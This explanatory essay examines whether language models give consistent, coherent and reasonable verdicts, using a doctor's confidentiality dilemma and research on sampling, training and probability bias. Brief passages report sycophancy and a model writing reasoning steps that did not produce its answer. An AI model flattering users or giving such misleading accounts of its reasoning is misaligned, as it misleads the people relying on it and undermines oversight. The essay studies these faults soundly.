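# Whether large language models are consistent and reasonable decision-makers, and why they are not simply intelligent

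## What would make a language model a consistent, reasonable or intelligent decision-maker?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each item in a fixed vocabulary is as the next piece of that text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to draft letters and write code, but also to make decisions, such as which applicant to interview, which of two essays is better, or whether a doctor should keep a secret. The reply usually looks like a considered judgement, with a verdict and reasons for it. Knowing whether the model is intelligent is not enough to determine how far to rely on that verdict, because a system can solve hard problems and still give a different verdict on the same case the next day.

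### From prompt to answer

Software splits the prompt, the text a user supplies, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, puts a typical vocabulary, the set of tokens a model can use, at 50,000 to 200,000. The model then uses billions of numbers set during training to calculate, from the prompt, a score for each token in its vocabulary.

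A score can be any number, positive or negative. The program converts the scores to probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that every value is positive and the values add up to 1. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with the prompt "The dog chased" and a three-word vocabulary. Scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

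The model outputs a list of probabilities for the next word. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the model supplies no "best" word and that picking one is a separate step. He compares that step to a dart landing at random on a line of length 1, divided into pieces as long as the probabilities of their words. "Cat" has the longest piece, but about one throw in three lands on another word. This random draw is called sampling. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token.

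The model adds the new token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It continues until it produces a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. Each sampled token therefore affects all the later ones. If a user asks whether a doctor should tell a family something and the first token happens to be "Yes", the next calculation includes that "Yes", and reasons for telling the family become the more likely continuation. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before the verdict. This delays the verdict, but the model generates the steps in the same way, token by token.

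According to Aboulalaâ, a highly probable sequence is typical of the language but not necessarily correct.

### What the three stages of training reward

The numbers inside the model come from training, which developers carry out in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model works through trillions of tokens, much of it text from the web. At each position it computes probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the token which in fact came next would have had a higher probability. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise as

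Σ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁),

the sum, over all positions t, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token xₜ in view of the tokens before it. The reward is for predicting text. Barolo points out that a model fresh from this stage does not follow instructions: it treats an instruction as one more text to continue.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls everything after that first stage post-training. It usually begins with training on examples of instructions and good replies. Then people compare several replies to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict which reply they would prefer, and the training procedure makes the replies that this network scores highly more probable. Barolo notes a side effect called sycophancy, in which the model tends to agree with the user's premises because agreeable replies score well.

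The third stage uses tasks whose results a program can check. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers in mathematics, coding and logic, and added a reward for using the required format. This method works only where a rule can establish the right answer. In practice the stages overlap. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that DeepSeek-R1 was trained in one phase with rule-based rewards alone and in a later phase with added preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

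Pre-training rewards a model for resembling what people have written about, for example, a doctor's duty of confidentiality, and those people disagree. Preference training rewards the reply that raters favour. The third stage hardly affects how the model answers such a question, because no program can grade the answer. In the standard forms just described, each reward also depends on a single text or reply, not on whether replies to different questions fit together. Consistency may still arise as a by-product, but this has to be tested.

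### One question of confidentiality, five properties

Suppose a patient with a serious illness has asked her doctor to keep it from her family. Her brother asks the doctor what is wrong with her. A user describes this situation to a model and asks whether the doctor should tell him. The patient is able to decide for herself and her illness endangers nobody else, so we will assume the right answer is no.

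*Correctness* is agreement with the facts or, for a value-laden question, with the answer that the best reasons support. A question is value-laden if its answer depends on what one holds to be good, right or important. One can look up whether local law permits the doctor to disclose, but there may be no answer that everyone accepts about whether the doctor ought to. Because people hold different values, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, look for requirements that a decision-maker must meet whichever values it is supposed to serve.

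*Consistency* means giving the same answer when someone repeats a question or asks it in an equivalent form. Libert and colleagues divide it into verdict stability and decisiveness. A model has verdict stability if its verdicts stay the same when the wording or punctuation changes. It is decisive if repeated runs of the same wording nearly all give the same verdict. A model can have either property without the other. For example, a model that answers "no" in every run of one phrasing and "yes" in every run of a paraphrase is decisive but unstable.

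Now suppose a model answers "yes, tell him, families have a right to know" in all of a hundred runs and under every rewording. It is perfectly consistent and would pass a consistency test, but on the assumption above it is wrong. Such tests are attractive because they need no answer key. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), a study of how models read eye charts, states their limit for that task, where reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

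A second model gives the right answer, "no", in eight runs out of ten and "yes" in the other two, so the doctor who consults it once has a one in five chance of being told to break the confidence. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, measures accuracy as the share of runs with the right answer and consistency as the share of questions answered correctly in all ten runs. A model that got every question right in eight runs out of ten would score 80 per cent on accuracy and zero on consistency. A model that always got the same four-fifths of the questions right and always failed the rest would score 80 per cent on both. Unlike the definition of consistency in the previous paragraphs, this measure depends on correctness, so a model that is wrong every time counts as inconsistent.

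*Coherence* concerns answers to different questions and whether they fit together. Offer a third model the doctor's options in pairs:

- Between telling the brother and refusing to comment, it picks refusing, because the patient asked for privacy.
- Between telling him and inventing a harmless explanation, it picks telling, because doctors should not lie.
- Between refusing and inventing, it picks inventing, because a refusal would itself reveal that something is wrong.

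A thoughtful person could defend any one of these answers, but together they form a cycle in which the model prefers refusing to telling, telling to inventing, and inventing to refusing. This violates transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. No one can score the three options so that the preferred one always has the higher score. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, construct the same pattern with three military targets. They conclude that such choices cannot have come from picking the lesser wrong each time, however good the reason given for each choice. Repeating the questions would not expose the fault, since the model might give the same three answers every time.

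Refusing may be a different act when the alternative is a lie, in which case the circular preferences need not be inconsistent. But if every pairing changes what the options are, a choice in one pair doesn't help predict the choice in the next, and that predictability is much of the reason coherence matters. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) argues that trust depends on it, because people can rely on an agent only if its choice in one situation gives them some idea of its choice in a related one.

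Estimates can clash in the same way as preferences. Suppose the model puts the chance that the brother will find out anyway at 50 per cent, and the chance of a family quarrel at 40 per cent if he does and 20 per cent if he does not. The overall chance of a quarrel must then be 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 30 per cent. If the model gives 10 per cent when asked directly, its estimates contradict one another, and we can tell this without knowing how likely a quarrel really is. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) distinguishes mismatches that come and go with the wording, which can be reduced by averaging over several phrasings, from those that persist under every phrasing, where asking again does not help.

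*Reasonableness* means changing an answer for relevant reasons and not for irrelevant ones, with values inside an acceptable range. For Ajayi and colleagues, that range is what a pluralistic society can accept, which allows some disagreement but not every view. Suppose the user adds that the patient has signed a form allowing the doctor to speak to her brother, and a fourth model switches from "no" to "yes". A reasonable adviser would make the same switch, although a simple count of changed answers would treat it as a fault. The brother's name is irrelevant, as is the user's mention that he would tell the brother. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) treats substantial shifts caused by such details as a sign that the model responds to features it should ignore.

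Some relevant changes come in degrees. If the illness were infectious, the danger to the brother could range from slight to grave. Libert and colleagues allow the verdict to stay the same or change as the danger grows, but not to change back.

People disagree about which details are relevant. Suppose two versions of a question about a patient's care differ only in whether the man asking is her husband or her brother. Those who give spouses a large say in medical care will think the difference matters, and others will not. A tester who treats the two versions as equivalent, and counts a changed answer as an inconsistency, has already taken a side. A misplaced comma is clearly irrelevant, but many of the interesting variations change details whose relevance people can disagree about.

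Reasonableness also covers how a model reaches its verdict. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy, Guyot et al., 2025) lists five skills: spotting the morally relevant features of a case, judging how much each matters, attaching reasons to them, combining them into a coherent judgement, and noticing when information is missing. The brother's question, for example, doesn't mention whether the illness is infectious, so the best reply might be to ask. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) also requires the recommendation to agree with the weighing that came before it. A reply that calls privacy the weightier concern and then recommends disclosure fails this requirement, whether or not disclosure is the right choice.

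Researchers define *intelligence* in several competing ways. Here it means, roughly, the ability to solve a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones. A very able model might know the law on medical secrecy in forty countries and find the strongest argument for either side, yet it could still answer "yes" in one run and "no" in the next. A printed notice in the surgery that forbids disclosure without written consent has no intelligence, but following it gives the right result for this patient and the same result every day. The notice is not reasonable either, because it allows no exception when the brother's life is at risk.

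### Decisions that nobody checks

Most of these faults do little harm when a doctor compares the model's reply with her own view and then decides for herself. They matter more the less people check the model's output. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that people increasingly deploy language models both as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions on their own. Wasson and colleagues list criminal justice, hiring, law, medicine and national security among the fields where models already serve as decision aids. A University of Alabama at Birmingham page describes a paper in *Nature* that one of its researchers wrote with colleagues from Google DeepMind and other universities. The page uses the allocation of organ transplants as its example. The researchers want evidence of moral competence before anyone gives a model such a task. A record of plausible advice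 is not sufficient evidence, because moral competence requires the model to reach acceptable answers in response to the considerations that make them acceptable.

Models may also be used less visibly, to mark essays or rank job applications. An erratic model will treat equally good candidates differently, and the candidates will not be able to tell. Models also grade other models. Barolo mentions that AI evaluators can replace people in making the preference comparisons for the second stage of training, so the next model can learn an evaluator's faults.

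When a language model works as an agent, its decisions can lead directly to actions. To let a model use a tool, developers train it to produce a short structured text that names a function and its inputs, and the surrounding software runs the function. If a clinic connected a model to its message system, the brother's enquiry might arrive by e-mail, and the model might output a command to send him the diagnosis, which nobody could undo. An assistant that got such requests wrong in 2 per cent of runs would disclose about twenty secrets over a thousand requests, and the clinic could not predict which ones. An assistant that was consistently wrong about a certain kind of request would disclose every secret of that kind, but a single well-chosen test would have revealed the fault.

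Testing a system beforehand helps only to the extent that it behaves the same way in use. Libert and colleagues point out that a meaningless variation may reverse the verdicts of any system without a coherent policy, so the sample a tester saw may not represent what the system does once deployed. A clinic that tested the brother's enquiry in a single wording would learn only how the assistant handles that wording.

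## Does predicting the next word rule out making judgements?

A clinic that tests an AI assistant before using it assumes that its verdicts come from a settled way of weighing cases. Some critics of language models deny this, arguing that a program built to continue text can produce the wording of a judgement without judging anything. If they are right, the program has not changed its mind when it gives a different verdict the next day, and it may only be repeating a common phrase when its verdict stays the same.

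### The argument from likely text

The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a language model for giving a high probability to the text that actually came next.
2. The training data consist of words alone, without the things the words refer to or the purposes of the people who wrote them.
3. A system can learn which words tend to follow which without grasping why anyone would write them, so it can produce a well-argued verdict without grasping the reasons in it.
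4. To judge is to reach a verdict because of the reasons for it. The model's output therefore only resembles a judgement.

Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known version of the second and third steps in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and argue that nobody can learn a relation by seeing only one side of it. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands talk through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts replying in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot work out a useful reply because it does not know what bears or sticks are.

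In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues applied the point to the large models of the time, such as GPT-3. They describe a language model as a system that joins sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. They call such a system a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means that chance plays a part. They attribute the appearance of judgement to readers, who automatically form a picture of a text's author and of what the author wants to convey. A doctor who reads that the patient's trust outweighs her brother's worry will picture someone who weighed the two, whether or not anyone did.

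Bender and colleagues also had experimental evidence. Models had scored well on tests of language understanding, but when researchers removed accidental cues from the test data, they found that the models had been relying on those cues.

A current model would give the islander sensible advice about the bear, since many people have written about bears, but defenders of the argument can reply that this only shows how much the model has read. The argument's weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. The third step claims that a system can produce a well-argued verdict without grasping the reasons, but the conclusion requires the stronger claim that language models actually do this. Bender and colleagues support this stronger claim by pointing out that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a good reason to doubt that a model intends to communicate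 anything, but a weaker reason to doubt that the considerations in a prompt determine the verdict, which is what matters to the doctor.

### Many characters and no single point of view

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, raise a different doubt by separating the simulator, which is the model together with the sampling procedure and the chat interface, from the characters it can generate. The training text contains discreet doctors, careless doctors, lawyers and gossips, and a prompt makes some of them more likely than others. Any of these characters may have a view on whether to tell the brother, but on this account the simulator has none, because the base model has no authentic voice underneath the roles.

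They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person settles on an object at the start. A model that replies that it has thought of something has not settled on an object in the same way. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A model's reasons could vary in the same way. After answering "no" to the doctor, it might cite privacy in one run and the law in another.

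The picture of a crowd of characters fits a model fresh from pre-training better than it fits a finished product. Ajayi and colleagues cite later experiments in which personas corresponded to stable representations inside the model that affect many parts of its behaviour. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) instructed models to show a trait, such as flattery, in some answers and to avoid it in others. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two sets of answers, and adding this difference, as a direction, to the model's activity made the trait stronger. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a direction that tracks how close a model is to its default role as a helpful assistant. Some conversations, including those with emotionally vulnerable users, tended to move models away from that role.

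Developers have thus made one character much more probable than the rest, and a tester can study that character's views. But the model may drift from that character in some conversations, including those with upset users, and the brother who writes to the clinic is likely to be upset.

Shanahan and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot once a model can act on the world through its users or through tools such as e-mail. This weakens the case for giving a played judgement less weight than a real one. If the clinic's assistant sends off the diagnosis, the patient loses her privacy whether the judgement was played or real.

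### A training goal does not fix a mechanism

Training rewards correct prediction, whatever computation produces it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) develops a parallel with biology at length. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds each year, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, which relies much less on hidden seeds. The need to find seeds explains why the nutcracker has a good memory, but we can't infer from it how that memory works, or that the bird has only a knack for finding seeds.

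The same holds for text. A model can learn to continue "17 + 34 =" by memorising the sum or by adding. Memorising doesn't help with sums that are missing from the training data, so training a model to predict text can itself favour adding. Whether a model has also learned to weigh reasons, as it may have learned to add, depends on how it works internally and can't be inferred from the training goal.

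Interpretability research tries to answer such questions by tracing which internal signals lead to an output. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found signals for "rabbit" before the model had produced any of the second line, which then ended in that word. When they suppressed these signals, the line ended in "habit", and when they put in signals for "green", it ended in "green".

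In another test, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Signals for Texas appeared inside the model before it answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with signals for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". So although a model outputs one token at a time, its computation can take account of a word several tokens ahead, or of a fact that appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. This would be hard to explain if the model only joined up familiar phrases.

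It still falls short of weighing a patient's privacy against her brother's worry. The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one worrying case, they gave the model a hard calculation and a user's guess at the result, and it worked backwards from the guess to steps that would lead to it. The written steps looked like a derivation but had not produced the answer. Other researchers have looked inside models for traces of utility, signals that track how strongly a model prefers an outcome, but that work depends on choice experiments to establish what the model prefers.

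Reinforcement learning weakens the first step of the argument, because it rewards a model for succeeding at a task rather than for matching text. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) treat this as a change in kind. They write that a language model is not an optimiser at all before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train it to act as one.

Their own results suggest that the training only partly succeeds. They put the same questions to several reasoning models, usually at least 30 times each, and split the error into two parts:

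error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs from run to run, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong option, and variance is the part that changes. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the models' errors the longer they reasoned or acted. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same science question or programming task. A system with a settled but mistaken view would instead repeat its errors.

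The argument from reinforcement learning is even weaker for the doctor's question, because no program can grade the answer. A model may carry careful habits over from mathematics to ethics, but it could earn the reward without doing so.

### When behaviour is enough to ascribe a belief

The best way to predict a chess computer's moves is to suppose that it wants to win and knows the rules. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. On his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them, and nothing further about its inner workings has to be true.

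If Dennett is right, next-word prediction cannot rule out judgement, because it concerns how the system came about, and all that matters is how well we can predict the system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and concerns to it. But his standard is demanding. If we treat the model as an adviser who cares about privacy, and its verdict flips when someone rewords the question, our prediction has failed and we lose our grounds for ascribing that concern. Ascribing beliefs also adds nothing if we can predict the verdicts equally well by assuming that the model will write what people usually write about such cases.

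A compromise is to ascribe the belief to the character the model is playing. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, notes that people who describe a model's behaviour as role-play can use words like "believes" with less risk of misleading themselves. This makes everyday talk about models easier but leaves open how stable the character is.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) looks beyond behaviour and sets four conditions for something inside a model to count as a representation of a belief. It should be accurate where the model has the relevant information. It should be coherent, so that confidence in a statement goes with doubt about its negation, for example. It should be uniform, with the same kind of representation working across different subjects. And the model must use it. Suppose researchers found a signal in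 the model's activity indicating that the patient has refused consent, but changing that signal made no difference to the advice. The signal would fail the last condition, and it would not be the model's belief in any sense that matters for the verdict.

The two approaches require different evidence, but under both, training a model to predict the next word does not by itself rule out its making judgements. Both also make belief depend on how well a model's answers fit together, which experiments can test.

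### What next-word prediction still leaves behind

A training goal can leave the mechanism open and still leave marks on behaviour. McCoy and colleagues set out to predict those marks from the goal alone. They start from Bayes' rule, by which the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor is how well the output fits the input. The second is how probable the output is as text, regardless of the input. Only the first should matter in a simple cipher such as rot-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, because a coded message has exactly one correct decoding. But a model estimates fit imperfectly, which leaves several decodings possible, and the second factor can then determine which one it produces.

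Suppose a model is decoding the coded form of the odd sentence "Well, if they don't code, so be it." In this invented example, the model rates the fit to the coded text at 0.6 for "code" and 0.2 for "come", but "come" is twenty times as probable in that place. Multiplying fit by probability gives a ratio of 0.6 to 4, so the model writes "come". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it calculated these two factors, not that it actually does so.

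To test the prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site. They made them less probable by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and less probable again by shuffling the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They also compared common tasks with rare ones of similar complexity. In all they ran eleven tasks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at temperature zero, so the random draw of tokens does not explain the errors. GPT-4's accuracy in six of the comparisons was as follows:

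| Task | Common or probable version | Rare or improbable version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Probable sentence as the answer: 51% | Improbable word sequence as the answer: 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probable sentence as the answer: 97% | Improbable word sequence as the answer: 53% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | Probable sentence as the input: 21% | Improbable word sequence as the input: 11% |
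| Forming an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Sorting numbers | Ascending order: 82% | Descending order: 80% |

In the last two rows, accuracy differs between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order but not between ascending and descending order. In a large sample of web text, alphabetical order is about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order are about equally common. The gap in accuracy is therefore unlikely to arise simply because sorting backwards is harder.

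The content of the wrong answers also fit the theory. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to make it odd but still grammatical. Both models then produced the ordinary word more often than the correct one, for example writing "a bridge of their own" instead of "a bridge of their owl". With a shift of ten letters, which is much rarer than rot-13, GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of the message, in one case the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

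McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in the peer-reviewed version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, and found that probability influenced these models too. They claim only that improbable cases are harder for language models than probable ones, not that models cannot solve them. Better prompting can raise the scores considerably. The study does not address the effects of post-training.

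In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did much better than its predecessors, but its accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order.

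On the acronym task, o1 scored almost equally well with first letters (100 per cent) and second letters (99.9 per cent), but it generated far more tokens before answering the second-letter version.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways probability might affect the reasoning. The model generates the steps as text, so they may lean towards likely wording. Or, when the model chooses between lines of reasoning, it may favour the one whose answer looks more plausible. The second would matter more for value-laden questions. A model could consider both sides of the doctor's case and still settle on the verdict people most often write, and readers could not tell why from its written reasoning.

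Models have improved greatly since o1. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a test of letter counting, one of the tasks on which GPT-4 had made errors. Across six models and 3,000 calls in each condition, 80.3 per cent of answers were correct without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with it. Reasoning therefore removed most of the errors, but the test did not compare probable with improbable answers, so it does not show whether the remaining errors still depend on how probable the answer is.

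Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, return to ciphers with a different design. They gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked which of the 26 possible shifts had produced them. Their analysis rests on the equation

observed log-odds = standing log-odds + evidence in the prompt + noise,

where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Random letters contain no evidence for any shift, so the middle term drops out, and averaging over many strings reduces the noise. What remains is the model's standing preference. A system without one would treat all shifts alike. Each of the three models clearly favoured some shifts over others, and the pattern differed from model to model. The study is not a replication of the earlier work, and results from small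 models may not hold for the largest ones, but it shows a way to measure what a model leans towards when the question gives it nothing to go on.

Each of these tasks has one correct answer or none, and none involves values. If the effect carries over to moral questions, we should expect it in cases that closely resemble a familiar one but differ in a detail that matters, and in cases where the reasons are evenly balanced.

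### Telling a judge from an imitator

Here, a judge is a system whose verdicts depend on the considerations relevant to the case, and an imitator is one whose verdicts depend on how texts about such cases usually go. On the doctor's question, the two will mostly give the same answer, because people have written about medical confidentiality for centuries and their usual verdict is also the well-supported one. A correct answer with good reasons is therefore weak evidence of which kind a system is.

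Repeating the same answer is weak evidence that a system is making judgements rather than imitating them. In the letter-counting test, GPT-5.4 without reasoning got one item wrong in every one of 100 calls. Variation doesn't prove that a system is an imitator either, because sampling can add some randomness to a verdict that otherwise follows the reasons. An orderly ranking of values doesn't settle the question. Ajayi and colleagues report a common objection among philosophers that such representations are easy to construct, since a utility function may fit a fixed set of choices without showing that the choices come from values that extend to new cases.

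Cases are more informative when the usual text and the relevant reasons support different answers. Following the experiment with "owl" and "own", a tester could take the standard confidentiality case and change only the patient's request, so that she asks the doctor to inform her family. Nearly all the words stay the same, but the right answer changes. An imitator should often give the familiar verdict anyway, and more often the rarer the altered case is in ordinary text. Rarity should have little effect on a judge's answer as long as the case is clear.

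The tester also needs changes that are equally rare but irrelevant, such as an unusual name for the brother. Otherwise a system that reacted to anything unusual would pass. The cases also have to be new, since the better-known variations may have been in the model's training data. Even then, a single failure would prove little, because people also misread cases that look like ones they know.

Another sign of judgement is whether a model's answers to different questions fit together. If it prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B, and if it prefers B to C as well, it should prefer A to C. Its probability estimates should also affect its decisions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests this by collecting three probability reports and thirteen yes-or-no decisions about the same case, then checking how well each set predicts the other. Someone who thought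 the brother was in serious danger would be more willing to tell him, whereas an imitator might give a plausible estimate and a plausible decision that don't fit together.

A tester can check for role-play by putting the same case in different settings, such as a lawyer's query, a distressed message or a scene from a novel. If the verdict changes with the setting, the model is playing several characters rather than acting as a single adviser. If the verdict stays the same, the model could be a judge or a character so well trained that it never gives way to another, and no pattern of choices can show which. Choices also can't refute the claim of Bender and colleagues that a model means nothing by what it writes, because they would say the same of a model with a perfect record. The clinic can leave that question open, but it does need to know whether the advice would change if the patient's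 wishes did.

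## What do a model's sampling probabilities say about its consistency?

A clinic that checks whether its AI assistant's advice follows the patient's wishes has to allow for chance, because the advice can change even when the question stays the same. The model's probabilities determine how often this happens. Researchers can read them directly from some models and estimate them for others by asking the same question many times. These probabilities also depend on software settings and details of the test, so they don't measure only how sure the model is.

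### How temperature affects agreement between runs

With the temperature included, the formula that turns scores into probabilities is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose only two answers have any real chance, A with a score of 1 and B with a score of 0. At T = 1, A has a probability of 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 0.73. At T = 0.5, dividing by T doubles both scores, and A gets 7.389 / (7.389 + 1), or 0.88. As T approaches 0, the probability of A approaches 1.

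Two independent runs agree if both give A or both give B. If p is the probability of A, this happens with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Temperature | Probability of A | Two runs agree | Ten runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are 1 and 0 in every row, so a lower temperature makes the answers repeat more often without changing which answer is more likely. The figures for two runs also overstate consistency, since two tosses of a fair coin would agree half the time.

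Whoever runs the software chooses the temperature, and users often don't know what it is. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) reports the results of 200 requests sent to each of six commercial models on 1 September 2026 without specifying a temperature. It lists the temperature as unknown because the providers do not disclose their defaults. If one assistant repeats itself more than another, the reason may be a different default temperature.

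### What zero temperature hides

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the formula matches a standard economic model of choice. In that model, a chooser adds random noise to the value of each option and takes the option with the highest total. The temperature sets the size of the noise. Without noise, the choice depends only on how the options rank, not on how far apart their values are.

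Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 51 per cent and "yes" 49 per cent for one wording of the doctor's question. At a temperature of 0, it answers "no" every time. A small rewording changes the probabilities to 49 and 51, and the model now answers "yes" every time. A tester who saw only the answers would conclude that the rewording had reversed the model's view, although the probabilities barely changed. At a temperature of 1, the tester would see both answers about equally often under either wording.

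Zero temperature can also hide a large change in a model's probabilities. If a rewording cuts the probability of "no" from 99 to 60 per cent, the model still answers "no" every time. In Libert and colleagues' terms, a temperature of zero makes almost any model decisive but does not guarantee that its verdicts are stable. To check for stability, a tester also has to vary the wording or look at the probabilities themselves.

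### Four reasons for an even split

When a model answers "yes" in half its runs and "no" in the other half, the split alone isn't enough to determine why. At least four explanations are possible, and each needs a different test.

| Reason for the split | Test | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference: the model treats both answers as equally good | Make one answer slightly better | The split shifts towards the improved answer |
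| Uncertainty about the facts | State the missing fact, first one way and then the other | Firm verdicts in opposite directions |
| A mixture of characters | Assign a role in the prompt | Each role gives a steady answer, but the roles disagree |
| Position bias | Swap the order of the answers | The choice follows the place in the list |

In the doctor's case, the missing fact might be whether the patient has agreed to disclosure. If the model firmly answers "yes" when told that she has and "no" when told that she has not, its answers were split because the question left out that fact. Asking the doctor would resolve the split, since more runs could not supply the fact.

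Position bias produces an even split only when the tester pools results from both orders of the answer options. If a model always picks the first option, it answers "yes" when "yes" comes first and "no" when "no" does, so the pooled answers split exactly in half. If the tester used only one order, the same model would look completely certain.

Buchanan and Foster measured how strong this effect can be. They offered twelve models, none of which reasoned before answering, a choice between two identical investments labelled A and B. An indifferent chooser should pick each label half the time. In nine of the twelve models, the less favoured label received less than 5 per cent of the probability on average, and in GPT-4o it received less than 1 per cent. A model can therefore give the same answer almost every time even when it has no reason to prefer either option.

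To remove the bias, they presented each pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two score gaps. Suppose investment X leads investment Y by 1.5 points when X is listed first, and Y leads X by 0.5 when Y is first, so the model picks the first option both times. Half the difference, (1.5 − 0.5) / 2, gives X a real lead of 0.5, and the remaining 1.0 is the advantage of being first. This advantage can reverse a choice only when the real lead is small, so a choice that changes with the order suggests near-indifference as well as position bias. Experiments on models' values need the same correction.

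In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o descriptions of people, with details such as age, income and party, and had it answer survey questions as each person would. They ran 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each at a temperature of 1, and in 57 of them the model gave the same answer every time. Fixing the character left little variation in most cases. But a model may answer just as rigidly without an assigned role, so the tester has to compare its answers with and without one before attributing a split in them to characters.

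### The first token and the written answer

Many researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, read the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of the reply, and count the more probable letter as the model's choice, without having it write an answer. This takes little compute because a single calculation gives both probabilities.

The usual procedure of comparing the first-token probabilities of the answer letters is unreliable when the model would have started its reply with something else. Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.90, "A" with 0.06 and "B" with 0.04. The procedure ignores "Sure" and gives A a share of 0.06 / 0.10, or 60 per cent. But if the model chooses B in nine out of ten replies that begin with "Sure", it chooses B about 85 per cent of the time overall.

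*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option letter most likely to begin a model's reply with the choice in the written reply. It put 414 opinion-survey questions to six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, with each question's options in ten different orders. The two answers differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3 per cent for the largest. Refusals explained much of the gap, though not all of it, because a model that declines to answer still assigns a probability to every letter.

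In one variation, the prompt included a sample question whose answer was "C". By the first-token method, the largest Llama 2 model then chose C about 85 per cent of the time, but its written answers were spread more evenly. The irrelevant letter in the example affected the first-token measurement much more than it affected the written answers.

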